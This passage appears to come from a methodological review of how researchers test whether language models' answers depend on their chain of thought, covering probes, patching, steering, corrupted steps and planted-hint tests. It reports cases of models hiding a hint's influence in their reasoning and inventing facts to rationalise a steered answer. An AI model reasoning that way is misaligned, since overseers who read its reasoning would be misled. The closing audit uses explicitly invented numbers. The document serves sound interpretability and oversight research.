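Patching can also make an unused representation look important by activating a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this false positive for patches that replace only part of a vector. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 1 for one partial sum and −1 for another, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, but later layers would respond strongly if it changed. A researcher patches the direction (1, 1) from a run with the vector (1, 0) into a run with (−1,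 0). The result is (0, 1). The change in the second entry alters the output, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model uses the partial sum stored in the first. Replacing the whole vector would have left the second entry at 0. Freezing attention could also activate a normally inactive pathway, because it combines attention weights from one run with values from another.

### Less disruptive tests

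The simplest precaution is to change every copy of a number consistently, as Kang and colleagues did with the two restatements of the sum. This doesn't show which copy the model normally uses, but that rarely matters if the question is only whether the answer depends on the written result.

Using several kinds of alteration also helps to identify side effects. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studied a chess model that reasons in four vectors instead of words. The study compared runs in which the vectors were left intact, replaced with an average vector, random noise or zeros, or removed. An effect that appears with only one kind of alteration may be a side effect of that alteration. If the reasoning is redundant, getting the same result from every alteration is still limited evidence, because the model can recover from all of them in the same way.

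Some experiments change the question but keep the reasoning text fixed. The reasoning tokens attend to the question, so their activations still change. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) prevents this by saving the keys and values at the reasoning tokens in every layer and reusing them after the prompt changes. It also shifts the position numbers to preserve the distances between tokens. The answer tokens' attention can still change, but the information available at the reasoning positions stays the same. Frozen attention instead fixes where each head attends and lets the information there change.

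Another option is resampling, in which the model writes the alternative reasoning itself, but it may repeat the removed idea a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* therefore resamples repeatedly to keep similar content from reappearing. It found that important planning statements tended to come back but had large effects once they were gone, so removing them only once could have made them look unimportant.

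Researchers can also give a model complete, unedited traces. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) swapped traces on 100 addition problems between two versions of a model from different stages of training, keeping traces with both correct and wrong answers. Which version wrote the reasoning affected the answers, especially once the reasoning was complete, and both versions responded similarly. Unedited traces avoid the abrupt errors that researchers introduce by editing, but two traces usually differ in many places, so researchers can't attribute a changed answer to any one step.

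## Testing whether the answer existed before the reasoning

Attention weights and interventions show what an answer draws on, but not when the model first had it. A model's activations may already favour 30 before it writes a word of its triangle derivation, yet the model can still attend to the end of the derivation and even change its answer when a researcher changes the last step. Researchers can check for the answer at every point in a transcript with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity such as the answer from a model's activations. Probing doesn't alter the run, so it can't cause the kind of shift in attention that Kang and colleagues found when they altered a number.

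### Training and checking a probe

A probe needs many problems in the same format, so that a given position plays the same role in each. The researcher picks a position *t* and a layer *l*, saves the residual-stream vector $h_{t,l}$ from every transcript, and labels it with the answer. The probe gives each possible answer *c* a score and picks the highest:

$$
\hat y=\arg\max_{c}\,\big(w_c\cdot h_{t,l}+b_c\big)
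$$

Training adjusts the vectors $w_c$ and the numbers $b_c$ until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. Training a separate probe for each position and layer shows where the answer is available. Because a linear probe only multiplies and adds, it should not be able to solve much of the problem itself.

The label can be the correct answer or the one the model eventually gives. The model's own answer is the better label for testing whether it had already settled on an answer, because it can settle on a wrong one.

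Researchers test a probe on problems it did not see in training, but it may still have learned the task instead of reading the model's result. If "2 + 3" appears in both the training and test problems, the probe can learn that a vector containing a 2 and a 3 goes with 5, whether or not the model has added them. To prevent this, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, kept every sum in the test set out of the training set. In the triangle problem, only one right triangle with whole-number sides has a perimeter of 30, so the researcher would have to train the probe to predict something that many triangles share, such as the perimeter's last digit.

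A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's 2019 version, the researcher gives each word a random label, keeps the labels the same in training and testing, and trains an identical probe to predict them. For arithmetic, the researcher could assign a random digit to each variable name. If the probe scores 90% on the real answers and 85% on the random digits, the 90% is weak evidence about the model. Always guessing the most common answer gives another useful baseline.

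### Arithmetic that models work out as they write

Kudo and colleagues used five levels of short equation systems in which every value is a single digit. In level 2, each equation uses only values that the model can already work out, while level 3 reverses the order. Level 4 adds an irrelevant equation, and level 5 needs a third operation. Three worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write its steps. For each level, the researchers trained probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000.

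The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B's final answer across all layers and all positions before or during the reasoning.

| Level | Example | Operations | Before reasoning | During reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
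| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

(Other tables in the paper give 100% for levels 2 and 3 during the reasoning, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

Across nine models from 3 to 34 billion parameters, probe accuracy on level 3 was between 17.8% and 26.0% before the reasoning and at least 93.2% during it. For five of the models, accuracy before the reasoning was exactly 17.8%. That is probably the share of the most common digit in the test set, which would mean that the probes found nothing and predicted that digit every time.

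The high figures during the reasoning are less surprising, since a model that is about to write the correct digit must favour it internally. It is more informative to ask where the answer first appears. Kudo and colleagues define this as the earliest position at which a probe in any layer exceeds 90% accuracy:

$$
t^{*}=\min\{\,t \;:\; \max_{l}\,\mathrm{acc}(t,l)>0.9\,\}
$$

In level 3, probes passed this threshold for the value of B in the written equation that states it, and for the value of A only in the last equation. Probes could often detect a value a few tokens before the model wrote it, but not much earlier. In level 4, they never reached the threshold for C, the irrelevant variable.

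The researchers then patched activations from one level 3 problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time, without changing the written text. They counted how often the model gave the first problem's result. Patching the question had little effect on the final answer, but patching the last steps of the reasoning often changed it. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the step "B = 5" and not on the earlier "B = 2 + 3", so Qwen2.5-7B seems to have looked up the written result instead of adding again.

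Kudo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is faithful. Their evidence shows more than the answer's dependence on the text, because each value became decodable at about the time the text stated it. But the examples in the prompt dictated the steps, and the problems gave the model little opportunity to write a misleading explanation. The fixed text also contained every number the model needed, so the question's weak effect doesn't rule out that the model could have answered from the question alone.

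### Questions with an early answer

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They got very different results from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that mostly require recall. For comparison, they used GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

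The researchers tried to identify the model's final answer from partial traces in three ways. A trained probe predicted it from the activations up to that point. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and either named the option the model seemed to favour or named none.

The researchers call their classifiers attention probes, but these do not inspect the model's own attention weights. An attention probe takes the residual-stream vectors from one layer at all positions so far and learns how much weight to give each of them. In its simplest form, it computes

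$$
\hat p=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(W\sum_{j\le t}\beta_j h_j+b\Big),\qquad \beta_j=\frac{\exp(u\cdot h_j)}{\sum_{m\le t}\exp(u\cdot h_m)}
$$

The researchers train *u*, *W* and *b*, so the weights $\beta_j$ belong to the classifier. A position with a large $\beta_j$ is useful for predicting the answer, but the model itself may hardly attend to it.

For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe averaged 88.0% accuracy over all positions, compared with 31.9% for an ordinary linear probe. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model does not keep its answer available at every token. Their linear probe's task was also harder than that of the arithmetic probes, because a single probe had to work at every position in traces with no common format.

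An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, close to chance. This control is weaker than it looks, because even a probe that could solve the questions itself would learn nothing from random labels that helps on held-out data, unless the labels follow a rule that also holds for new questions. The comparison between layers is more convincing. Probes on DeepSeek-R1's early layers did poorly even though those layers process the same text, and accuracy rose sharply at about layer 20.

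On MMLU-Redux, the probes identified the final answer well before the monitor did, but on GPQA-Diamond they identified it only gradually. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe began with at least 90% confidence in the final answer and never dropped below that. The probes were trained on MMLU-Redux, which may have lowered their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answering needs no training and showed the same trend.

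Boppana and colleagues summarise this with a performativity rate, the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two rates were closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Some of the gap between the probe and the monitor on easy questions may come from the monitor's instructions to decline rather than guess too early.

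The researchers also used the probe to stop the reasoning once it was confident enough. They report savings of up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The paper also gives savings of 68% and 50% at 97% of the original performance, so the figures depend on the chosen confidence threshold. Since the probe supplies the answer after an early exit, these savings show that much of the text was unnecessary for predicting the answer, but not that the model would have given the same answer if it had stopped there.

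### Steering the early answer

If an early answer influences the final one, changing the early answer should change the final one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), using five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four kinds of two-choice question. For each kind of question, they took 500 examples and averaged the activations at the last token before the reasoning, separately for examples where the model went on to answer "yes" and those where it answered "no". They used the difference between the two averages as both a probe and a steering vector.

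The probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly on two of the tasks. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
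| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

Adding the steering vector while the model wrote its response often flipped the answer, and did so more often than adding random orthogonal vectors of the same length. When the answer flipped, the reasoning sometimes included an invented fact to support it. In one case, the model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then judged a sports statement on that basis. In other cases, it stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

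The flips show that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the model normally settles its answer before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token of the response, including the answer, so it may simply have made "yes" or "no" more likely at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer, to separate its effect on the reasoning from its direct effect on the answer. They also tried one reasoning model, where probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer.

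Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call an external tool. Probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. This early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. At the strongest settings, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Steering with a vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision flipped none.

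Some of the early signal may reflect the type of request rather than a decision. One benchmark mixes questions that the available tools can answer with questions they can't, and a probe could learn to tell the two sets apart. The steering also continued during the reasoning. On the other benchmark, it made Qwen3-4B call an unneeded tool in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without, so part of the effect probably occurs through the reasoning text.

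### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how much the tasks require the model to work out. A model can often recall the answer to an MMLU-Redux question or recognise an anachronism, but a logical deduction requires it to combine several premises. Kudo and colleagues make this point about Cox's earlier work, noting that the probe performed poorly on the one task that resembles their arithmetic problems.

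Difficulty also depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux, averaged over the whole trace, was 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one, and 88.0% for the full model. At the start of the reasoning, the smallest model's probe was close to chance. One model can therefore have an early answer to a question when another does not.

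A low probe score can also have other causes. On logical deduction, reasoning did not help Gemma 2 2B (62.4% accuracy without it and 62.2% with it), yet the AUROC was only 0.688. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 24.2 points, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.878. The smaller model's answers may have been partly random, which would make them hard to predict from any earlier point. A researcher should therefore check that the model gives the same answer when asked the same question again before concluding that the reasoning settled it.

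The examples given to the model also affect how often probes find the answer before the response. When Kudo and colleagues repeated level 3 with examples that gave the answer immediately, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of the problems. The best probe before the response found the final answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.9% when the examples included full steps and 34.8% when they stated only the intermediate results. The model seems to do more of the calculation in advance when it writes out fewer steps. Failing to find an early answer therefore doesn't prove that the model needed its written reasoning.

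### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026), for example, models read a string of brackets and had to name the next closing one. Probes on Gemma-2-9B recovered the stack depth, the number of brackets still open, with 82.0% accuracy, but the model got 0.0% of the answers right.

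The other two models in the study make the mismatch clearer.

| Model | Probe accuracy for stack depth | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 81.1% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 64.4% |

The model with the best task accuracy had the lowest probe accuracy. The evidence doesn't establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma has the right internal state but can't turn it into an answer. The written steps state the depth, as in "Seen '{', stack depth is 2", and the probes used activations from the end of each step, so they may have picked up a number already in the text. Knowing the depth is also not enough to answer, because the model needs to know which type of bracket is open. A score of exactly 0% is worse than guessing and could be due to a problem with the output format.

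In the arithmetic experiments, when Llama-3.2-3B gave a wrong result, probes had often found the correct value in its activations at an earlier position. In one problem where B was 4, a probe read 4, but the model wrote 0.

Later reasoning can also override an early answer. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a print statement in Python 3. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 reached about 90% confidence in an option that fits Python 2. At step 38 the difference between the versions came up in the reasoning, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Misleading reasoning can have the same effect. On the anachronism task, the probes were nearly perfect, yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an incorrect version, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

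Steering a model along a probe's direction can test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes, but if steering doesn't change the model's behaviour, the result is hard to interpret. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that the direction that best predicts whether an answer will be correct may not be the best one for changing behaviour. Failure to decode an answer is also inconclusive, since attention probes on DeepSeek-R1 decoded answers that linear probes could not.

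Patching the early activations gives more direct evidence. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B could read the value of B before the reasoning 50.5% of the time in the level 3 problems. But when Kudo and colleagues patched the equation for B in the question, the model's later statement of B almost never changed. It depended on the copy of the equation the model had just written in its reasoning.

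## Combining internal checks with behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, researchers change the question or the written reasoning and look only at the output. This can show that the answer changed, but not how the edit affected it. Internal checks can trace that process, but they provide little evidence of how often a model gives a different answer in practice. Researchers can learn more by using both on the same transcript, provided they know which claim each one tests.

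| Test | What the researcher does | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer | Dependence on the missing steps |
| Added mistakes | Puts an error into one step and lets the model continue | Dependence on that step |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with dots | Dependence on the words rather than the extra positions |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the reasoning | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information, which matters for faithfulness |
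| Planted hint | Adds a suggested answer to the question | Whether the reasoning discloses the hint, which is one part of faithfulness |

None of these tests measures reading. Most of them measure dependence, although papers often report the results as faithfulness.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first four tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains averaged only four sentences.

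For early answering, they cut each chain after every sentence and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full chain. Their score, the area over the curve (AOC), is the area between this agreement curve and 100%. A model that gives its final answer at every cut scores 0. For added mistakes, a second model wrote an incorrect version of one sentence, and the original model continued from there. The table shows four of the tasks.

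| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model's answers depended on its reasoning more on LogiQA than on any other task except AQuA, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. The reasoning must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected. A researcher who compared only accuracy with and without reasoning would have missed this dependence.

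A test that looks only for the answer implied by an added mistake can miss cases where the model followed the mistake. In one AQuA problem, the mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model reasoned correctly from there to a result of 6%. Since 6% was not among the options, the model chose 4.67%. Its answer depended on the altered step, even though it was not the answer the mistake implied.

Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve this model's accuracy, although Brauer and colleagues later found that some larger models do benefit from filler. Paraphrasing also made little difference to accuracy, so the model was probably not encoding useful information in its punctuation or choice of words. But paraphrasing can't detect every code. A reworded version of the coded Catalan sequence would still contain the numbers 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, so the program would still work.

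Lanham and colleagues note that they had no separate way to see the model's real reasoning process, so they could not tell how much weight to give each test. Internal checks partly fill this gap. For example, if cutting the last sentence of the chain of thought changes the answer, attention suppression can help show whether the model copied a total from that sentence or used several earlier steps.

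### Following the model's confidence

Early answering can record a probability as well as an answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, calculated a confidence trajectory for each response:

$$
c_i=P(A_f\mid \text{prompt},r_1,\dots,r_i)
$$

Here $A_f$ is the answer the model eventually gives and $r_1,\dots,r_i$ are the reasoning steps so far. A rising trajectory means the steps make this answer more likely. The researchers tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about commonsense, logic and science.

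Distilled reasoning models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The distilled group included R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, in which Zhang and colleagues had measured substantial attention from the answer to the reasoning. The two findings are consistent, but they come from different tasks. Distilled models may also be unusually bad at answering before reasoning, which would inflate the number of changes.

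In the distilled models, confidence often rose sharply at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole chain was necessary. But the last step often states the answer, and a model that just copied it would show the same jump. Changing the stated answer while leaving the earlier steps intact would help separate the two explanations.

A flat trajectory can also be misleading. A rise from 0.990 to 0.999 is almost invisible on a plot of probabilities, yet it multiplies the odds of the answer by about ten, from 99:1 to 999:1. Plotting the logit difference as well would reveal such changes.

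### Scoring single steps

Ye and colleagues measure a step's importance with Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). They corrupt one step, delete everything after it and compare the result with the complete chain:

$$
\text{NLDD}=100\times\frac{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|},\qquad LD=\frac{\ell_{\text{correct}}-\ell_{\text{best other}}}{S}
$$

*LD* is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token, divided by *S*, the average spread of the model's logits. If *LD* falls from 4.0 to 1.0, the NLDD is 75. Dividing by *S* is supposed to make scores comparable between models, but a model has the same *S* in both runs, so it cancels out of the NLDD formula. Any comparability comes from dividing by the clean value of *LD*.

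Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon as the step with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first step. In their abstract, they put it at 70–85% of the chain and describe later steps as having little or even negative effect. In their results table, however, the horizon ranges from 62% to 100% of the chain, and only three of the nine combinations of model and task fall between 70% and 85%. The horizon came at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, step 9 or 11 of 12 on bracket matching, and step 11 or 16 of 16 on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. The claim about later steps cannot apply when the horizon is at step 16 of 16, because no steps follow it.

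Deleting the later steps also makes the score harder to interpret. A high NLDD may reflect the loss of the chain's conclusion rather than the corrupted step. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean the earlier steps were already enough. Comparing the corrupted chain with a correct chain cut at the same point would isolate the effect of the error.

Gemma-2-9B got 99% of the PrOntoQA problems right, but its average NLDD was −52.5, so corrupting the reasoning made the correct answer more likely. On the same task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.6 and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 84.3, according to the paper's tables (the text swaps these two values). Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning is a rationalisation with no functional role.

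A negative score is evidence against the conclusion that Gemma ignores its reasoning. If it did, corrupting the reasoning would change nothing and the NLDD would be near 0. A fall from 4.0 to 1.0 and a rise from 4.0 to 6.1 both show that the text affects the output, and the rise gives an NLDD of −52.5. The negative score suggests that the steps don't support the answer in the way they appear to. It could also be partly an artefact, because some corruptions insert a negation, such as "No wumpus is a zumpus", which could push the model towards "False" when that is the correct answer. Reporting true and false items separately would test this, and patching the corrupted step alone would show whether the effect comes from its content or from the deleted text.

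### Steps that seem to do nothing

A step can matter without being necessary. In a post on an early version of their work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of steps. Some work together with earlier steps, so corrupting either changes the answer. Others duplicate earlier steps, so either is enough. A correct check at the end of a derivation is often a duplicate, so a simple test that corrupts only the check would leave the answer unchanged and wrongly suggest that the check is irrelevant.

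Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small random changes to their numbers. Their True-Thinking Score (TTS) is

$$
\text{TTS}=\tfrac12\big(|p_{11}-p_{10}|+|p_{01}-p_{00}|\big)
$$

Each *p* is the probability that the model gives its original final answer when researchers stop it right after the step and ask for a result. The first subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact, and the second is 1 if the step itself is intact. Suppose a step that checks the derivation has $p_{11}=0.95$, $p_{10}=0.94$, $p_{01}=0.60$ and $p_{00}=0.10$. Corrupting this step lowers the probability by only 0.01 when the earlier steps are intact, but by 0.50 when they are corrupted. The TTS is the average of these two differences, (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255.

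Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its TTS is at most 0.005. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this definition, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved Nemotron's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so the scores can be used to identify text that the model doesn't need.

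A low score still doesn't show that a step is decorative. The researchers ask for the answer immediately after each step, so an early step that makes progress may score near zero because the model can't yet work out the answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 whether or not "25 + 144 = 169" is intact, the step scores 0, even if every later line builds on it. The procedure also changes only numbers, so it can't alter a purely verbal plan. Bogdan and colleagues found that plans had some of the largest effects when the model could continue reasoning.

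Zhao and colleagues also compared steering with direct changes to attention. They selected cases in which R1-Qwen-7B answered correctly despite a numerical error in one step, and tried to make it use the faulty step. On one set of competition problems, adding a steering vector to the step's tokens at the most effective layer changed 55.0% of the answers. Multiplying attention to those tokens by 100 in a single layer changed 6.2%, and adding a random vector changed 4.0%. Steering also increased attention to the steered tokens by an average of 193%.

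The post concludes that attention alone doesn't drive the model's reasoning. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because it altered attention in only one layer at a time and information can travel through the others. But it shows that increasing one layer's attention to a step is rarely enough to make the model use that step.

The opposite test, making a model disregard an error it had followed, is less convincing. Random vectors restored the correct answer in 76.5% of Nemotron's cases on one dataset, compared with 91.2% for the steering vector. Much of the recovery must therefore come from disturbing the faulty step, rather than from the specific vector used.

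### Planted hints and disclosure

In a hint test, the researcher runs a question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option, keeps the cases where the answer switches to that option, and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

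In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim about the model's own earlier answer, and a stolen answer key. The models switched to the suggested option in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

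These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. For the main results, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as acknowledgement. For the professor hints, the rate was 53.9% by the first method and 97.3% by the second, so models mention a hint much more often than they admit to using it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the second method, at 98.9%, but seventh by the first, at 68.3%.

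DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the rate in the 2025 study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the gap. A model's disclosure rate can therefore vary between studies.

The measured disclosure rate also depends on whether researchers check the reasoning or the answer. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users did. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but answers are often short and may leave out most of the reasoning. Even so, someone who sees only the answer is less likely to learn about the hint.

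Measuring how much a model's answer attends to its reasoning can't show whether the model has disclosed a hint. Suppose a question includes a hint that a triangle's perimeter is 32. One model writes a false derivation that ends in 32 without mentioning the hint, and its answer attends almost entirely to that derivation. Another writes "I'll go with the suggested 32", and its answer attends mostly to the hint in the question. The first model's answer attends more to its reasoning, even though that reasoning is less honest.

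In behavioural tests, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a model can depend strongly on its chain of thought while concealing a hint, or depend on it very little while disclosing one. In two small distilled models, reasoning that concealed a hint still raised the model's confidence in the suggested answer step by step. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, confidence in that answer was high from the start, even when the reasoning openly acknowledged the hint.

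Internal checks can supplement a hint test. Attention from the reasoning to the hint shows where the model may have used the hint, and blocking that attention tests whether the suggested answer came through the reasoning or directly from the question. But someone still has to read the reasoning to decide whether it discloses the hint's influence.

### Four combinations of reading and change

An attention measurement and a behavioural result for the same passage can combine in four ways. Attention is "high" if it is clearly above what an unrelated trace of the same length receives, and "changed" refers to one particular alteration of the passage.

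| Reading | Answer | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Changed | The answer depends on the passage | Patch in a different result and see whether the answer follows it |
| High | Unchanged | Redundancy, repair or structural attention | Change every copy of the information consistently |
| Low | Changed | A relay or a few decisive heads | Block the passage from all later tokens, then test individual heads |
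| Low | Unchanged | The answer bypasses the passage | Delete the reasoning and probe for an earlier answer |

The best evidence that an answer depends on a sentence in the chain of thought is high attention to that sentence, together with a change in the answer when the number in it is altered. These two findings could still be unrelated, because attention heads might attend to the sentence for its layout while the altered number reaches the answer by another route. If patching the sentence with activations that encode 32 changes the answer from 30 to 32, the findings are related.

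High attention to a passage can be meaningful even if editing the passage doesn't change the answer. In Kang and colleagues' addition experiment, GPT-OSS-20B's answer did not reflect a change to one statement of the sum but almost always reflected a change to both. Researchers can detect this kind of redundancy by changing every statement of the same information consistently. If the answer still doesn't change, they can freeze the attention pattern to look for repair. If attention stays equally high when unrelated text replaces the passage, the heads are probably responding to the passage's structure.

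When measured attention to a passage is low but the behavioural test changes the answer, the researcher has often measured attention from the wrong place. A later sentence, the closing marker or the start of the answer may have relayed the information. A relay is likely if blocking attention to the passage from every later token has a large effect but blocking it from the answer alone does not. If both have a large effect, a few heads may be reading the passage directly, but their attention is too diluted to notice in an average over a thousand heads.

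Low attention to part of the trace and an unchanged answer in the behavioural test suggest that the model bypasses that part and gets its answer from the question or elsewhere in the trace. Finding the answer with a probe before the reasoning begins would support this, though the model doesn't always use an answer that a probe can decode. The researcher should also run the same tests on a positive control, such as the hexadecimal conversion, to check that the tests can detect dependence.

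### A protocol from cheap to costly

For one question, a sensible order is as follows:

1. Write down the claim, then run the question about 20 times with reasoning and 20 times without.
2. Ask for the answer after each step and record its probability.
3. Change one result in the reasoning, then every copy of that result.
4. Rerun the original transcript to measure attention, and repeat with an unrelated trace of the same length.
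5. Block attention to the reasoning, with controls for deletion and for an irrelevant passage.
6. Patch activations from a transcript with a different result.
7. If the claim is about faithfulness, alter an intermediate result to see whether the next step does what it describes, and plant a hint.
8. Train a probe if it is still unclear whether the answer existed earlier.

The first three steps need no access to activations, though the second needs token probabilities and the third needs control over the reasoning text. Probing comes last because one question isn't enough to train a probe. A researcher studying a whole dataset might probe earlier, since the work of training the probe is then spread over many questions.

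Scoring every step takes more compute, because the TTS requires four forced answers per step, or 576 for a trace of 144 sentences. Resampling the same trace would take far more compute than this.

### An invented audit

Suppose an open model with 8 billion parameters has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 20 cm and 99 cm. This triangle is much less common in textbooks than the 5-12-13 triangle. In its chain of thought, the model adds 400 and 9,801 to get 10,201, writes that number again when taking the square root to get 101, adds the sides to get 220, and then restates the total. The claim to test is that the answer depends on the written total. The numbers in the table are invented.

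| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 220 in 19 of 20 runs with reasoning and 2 of 20 without |
| Early answering | Probability of 220: 0.08 before the reasoning, 0.10 after 10,201, 0.62 after 101, 0.97 at the end |
| One total changed to 230 | Answer is 220 in 18 of 20 runs |
| Both totals changed to 230 | Answer is 230 in 17 of 20 runs |
| Attention, without the first token | Reading share 0.61, or 0.49 with an unrelated trace |
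| Suppression | Logit difference falls from 5.0 to 0.6 |
| Controls for suppression | 0.5 with the reasoning deleted, 4.8 with an irrelevant passage blocked |
| Patching | NLD of 0.80 from a run with 220, 0.05 from a run with 240 |
| Both copies of 10,201 changed to 10,404 | 102 and then 221 in 13 of 20 runs, correction in 5, 101 anyway in 2 |
| Planted hint of 230 | Answer is 220 in 19 of 20 runs |

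The early tests make it unlikely that the model is reciting a memorised answer. It rarely gets 220 without the reasoning, and most of its confidence appears once it has the third side. Changing one total rarely changes the answer, which seems to contradict this. The reading share is well above the baseline, so the result counts as high reading and no change, and the next test is to change both totals. The answer then changes to match in 17 runs. In the other three, the model may have added 20, 99 and 101 again.

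The suppression test measures the logit of 220 minus the logit of 230. Blocking the answer's attention to the reasoning had nearly the same effect as deleting the reasoning, so the block probably didn't break the model. The irrelevant passage received about as much attention as the reasoning, but blocking attention to it made little difference.

For the patch, the researcher starts from the transcript with both totals changed, where the logit difference is −3.0. Copying in the activations from the two original totals raises it to 3.4. The NLD is (3.4 + 3.0)/(5.0 + 3.0) = 0.80, well above the 0.375 at which the answer flips. Activations from a transcript with totals of 240 raise the logit difference only to −2.6, an NLD of 0.05. The effect therefore requires restoring 220, not just erasing 230.

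The last two tests concern faithfulness. If the model takes the square root of the written number, 10,404, it should continue with 102 and a perimeter of 221. It does so in 13 runs. In two others it writes 101 without comment, so it must get the third side from somewhere else. The planted hint provides almost no information about faithfulness, because it had no influence for the model to conceal.

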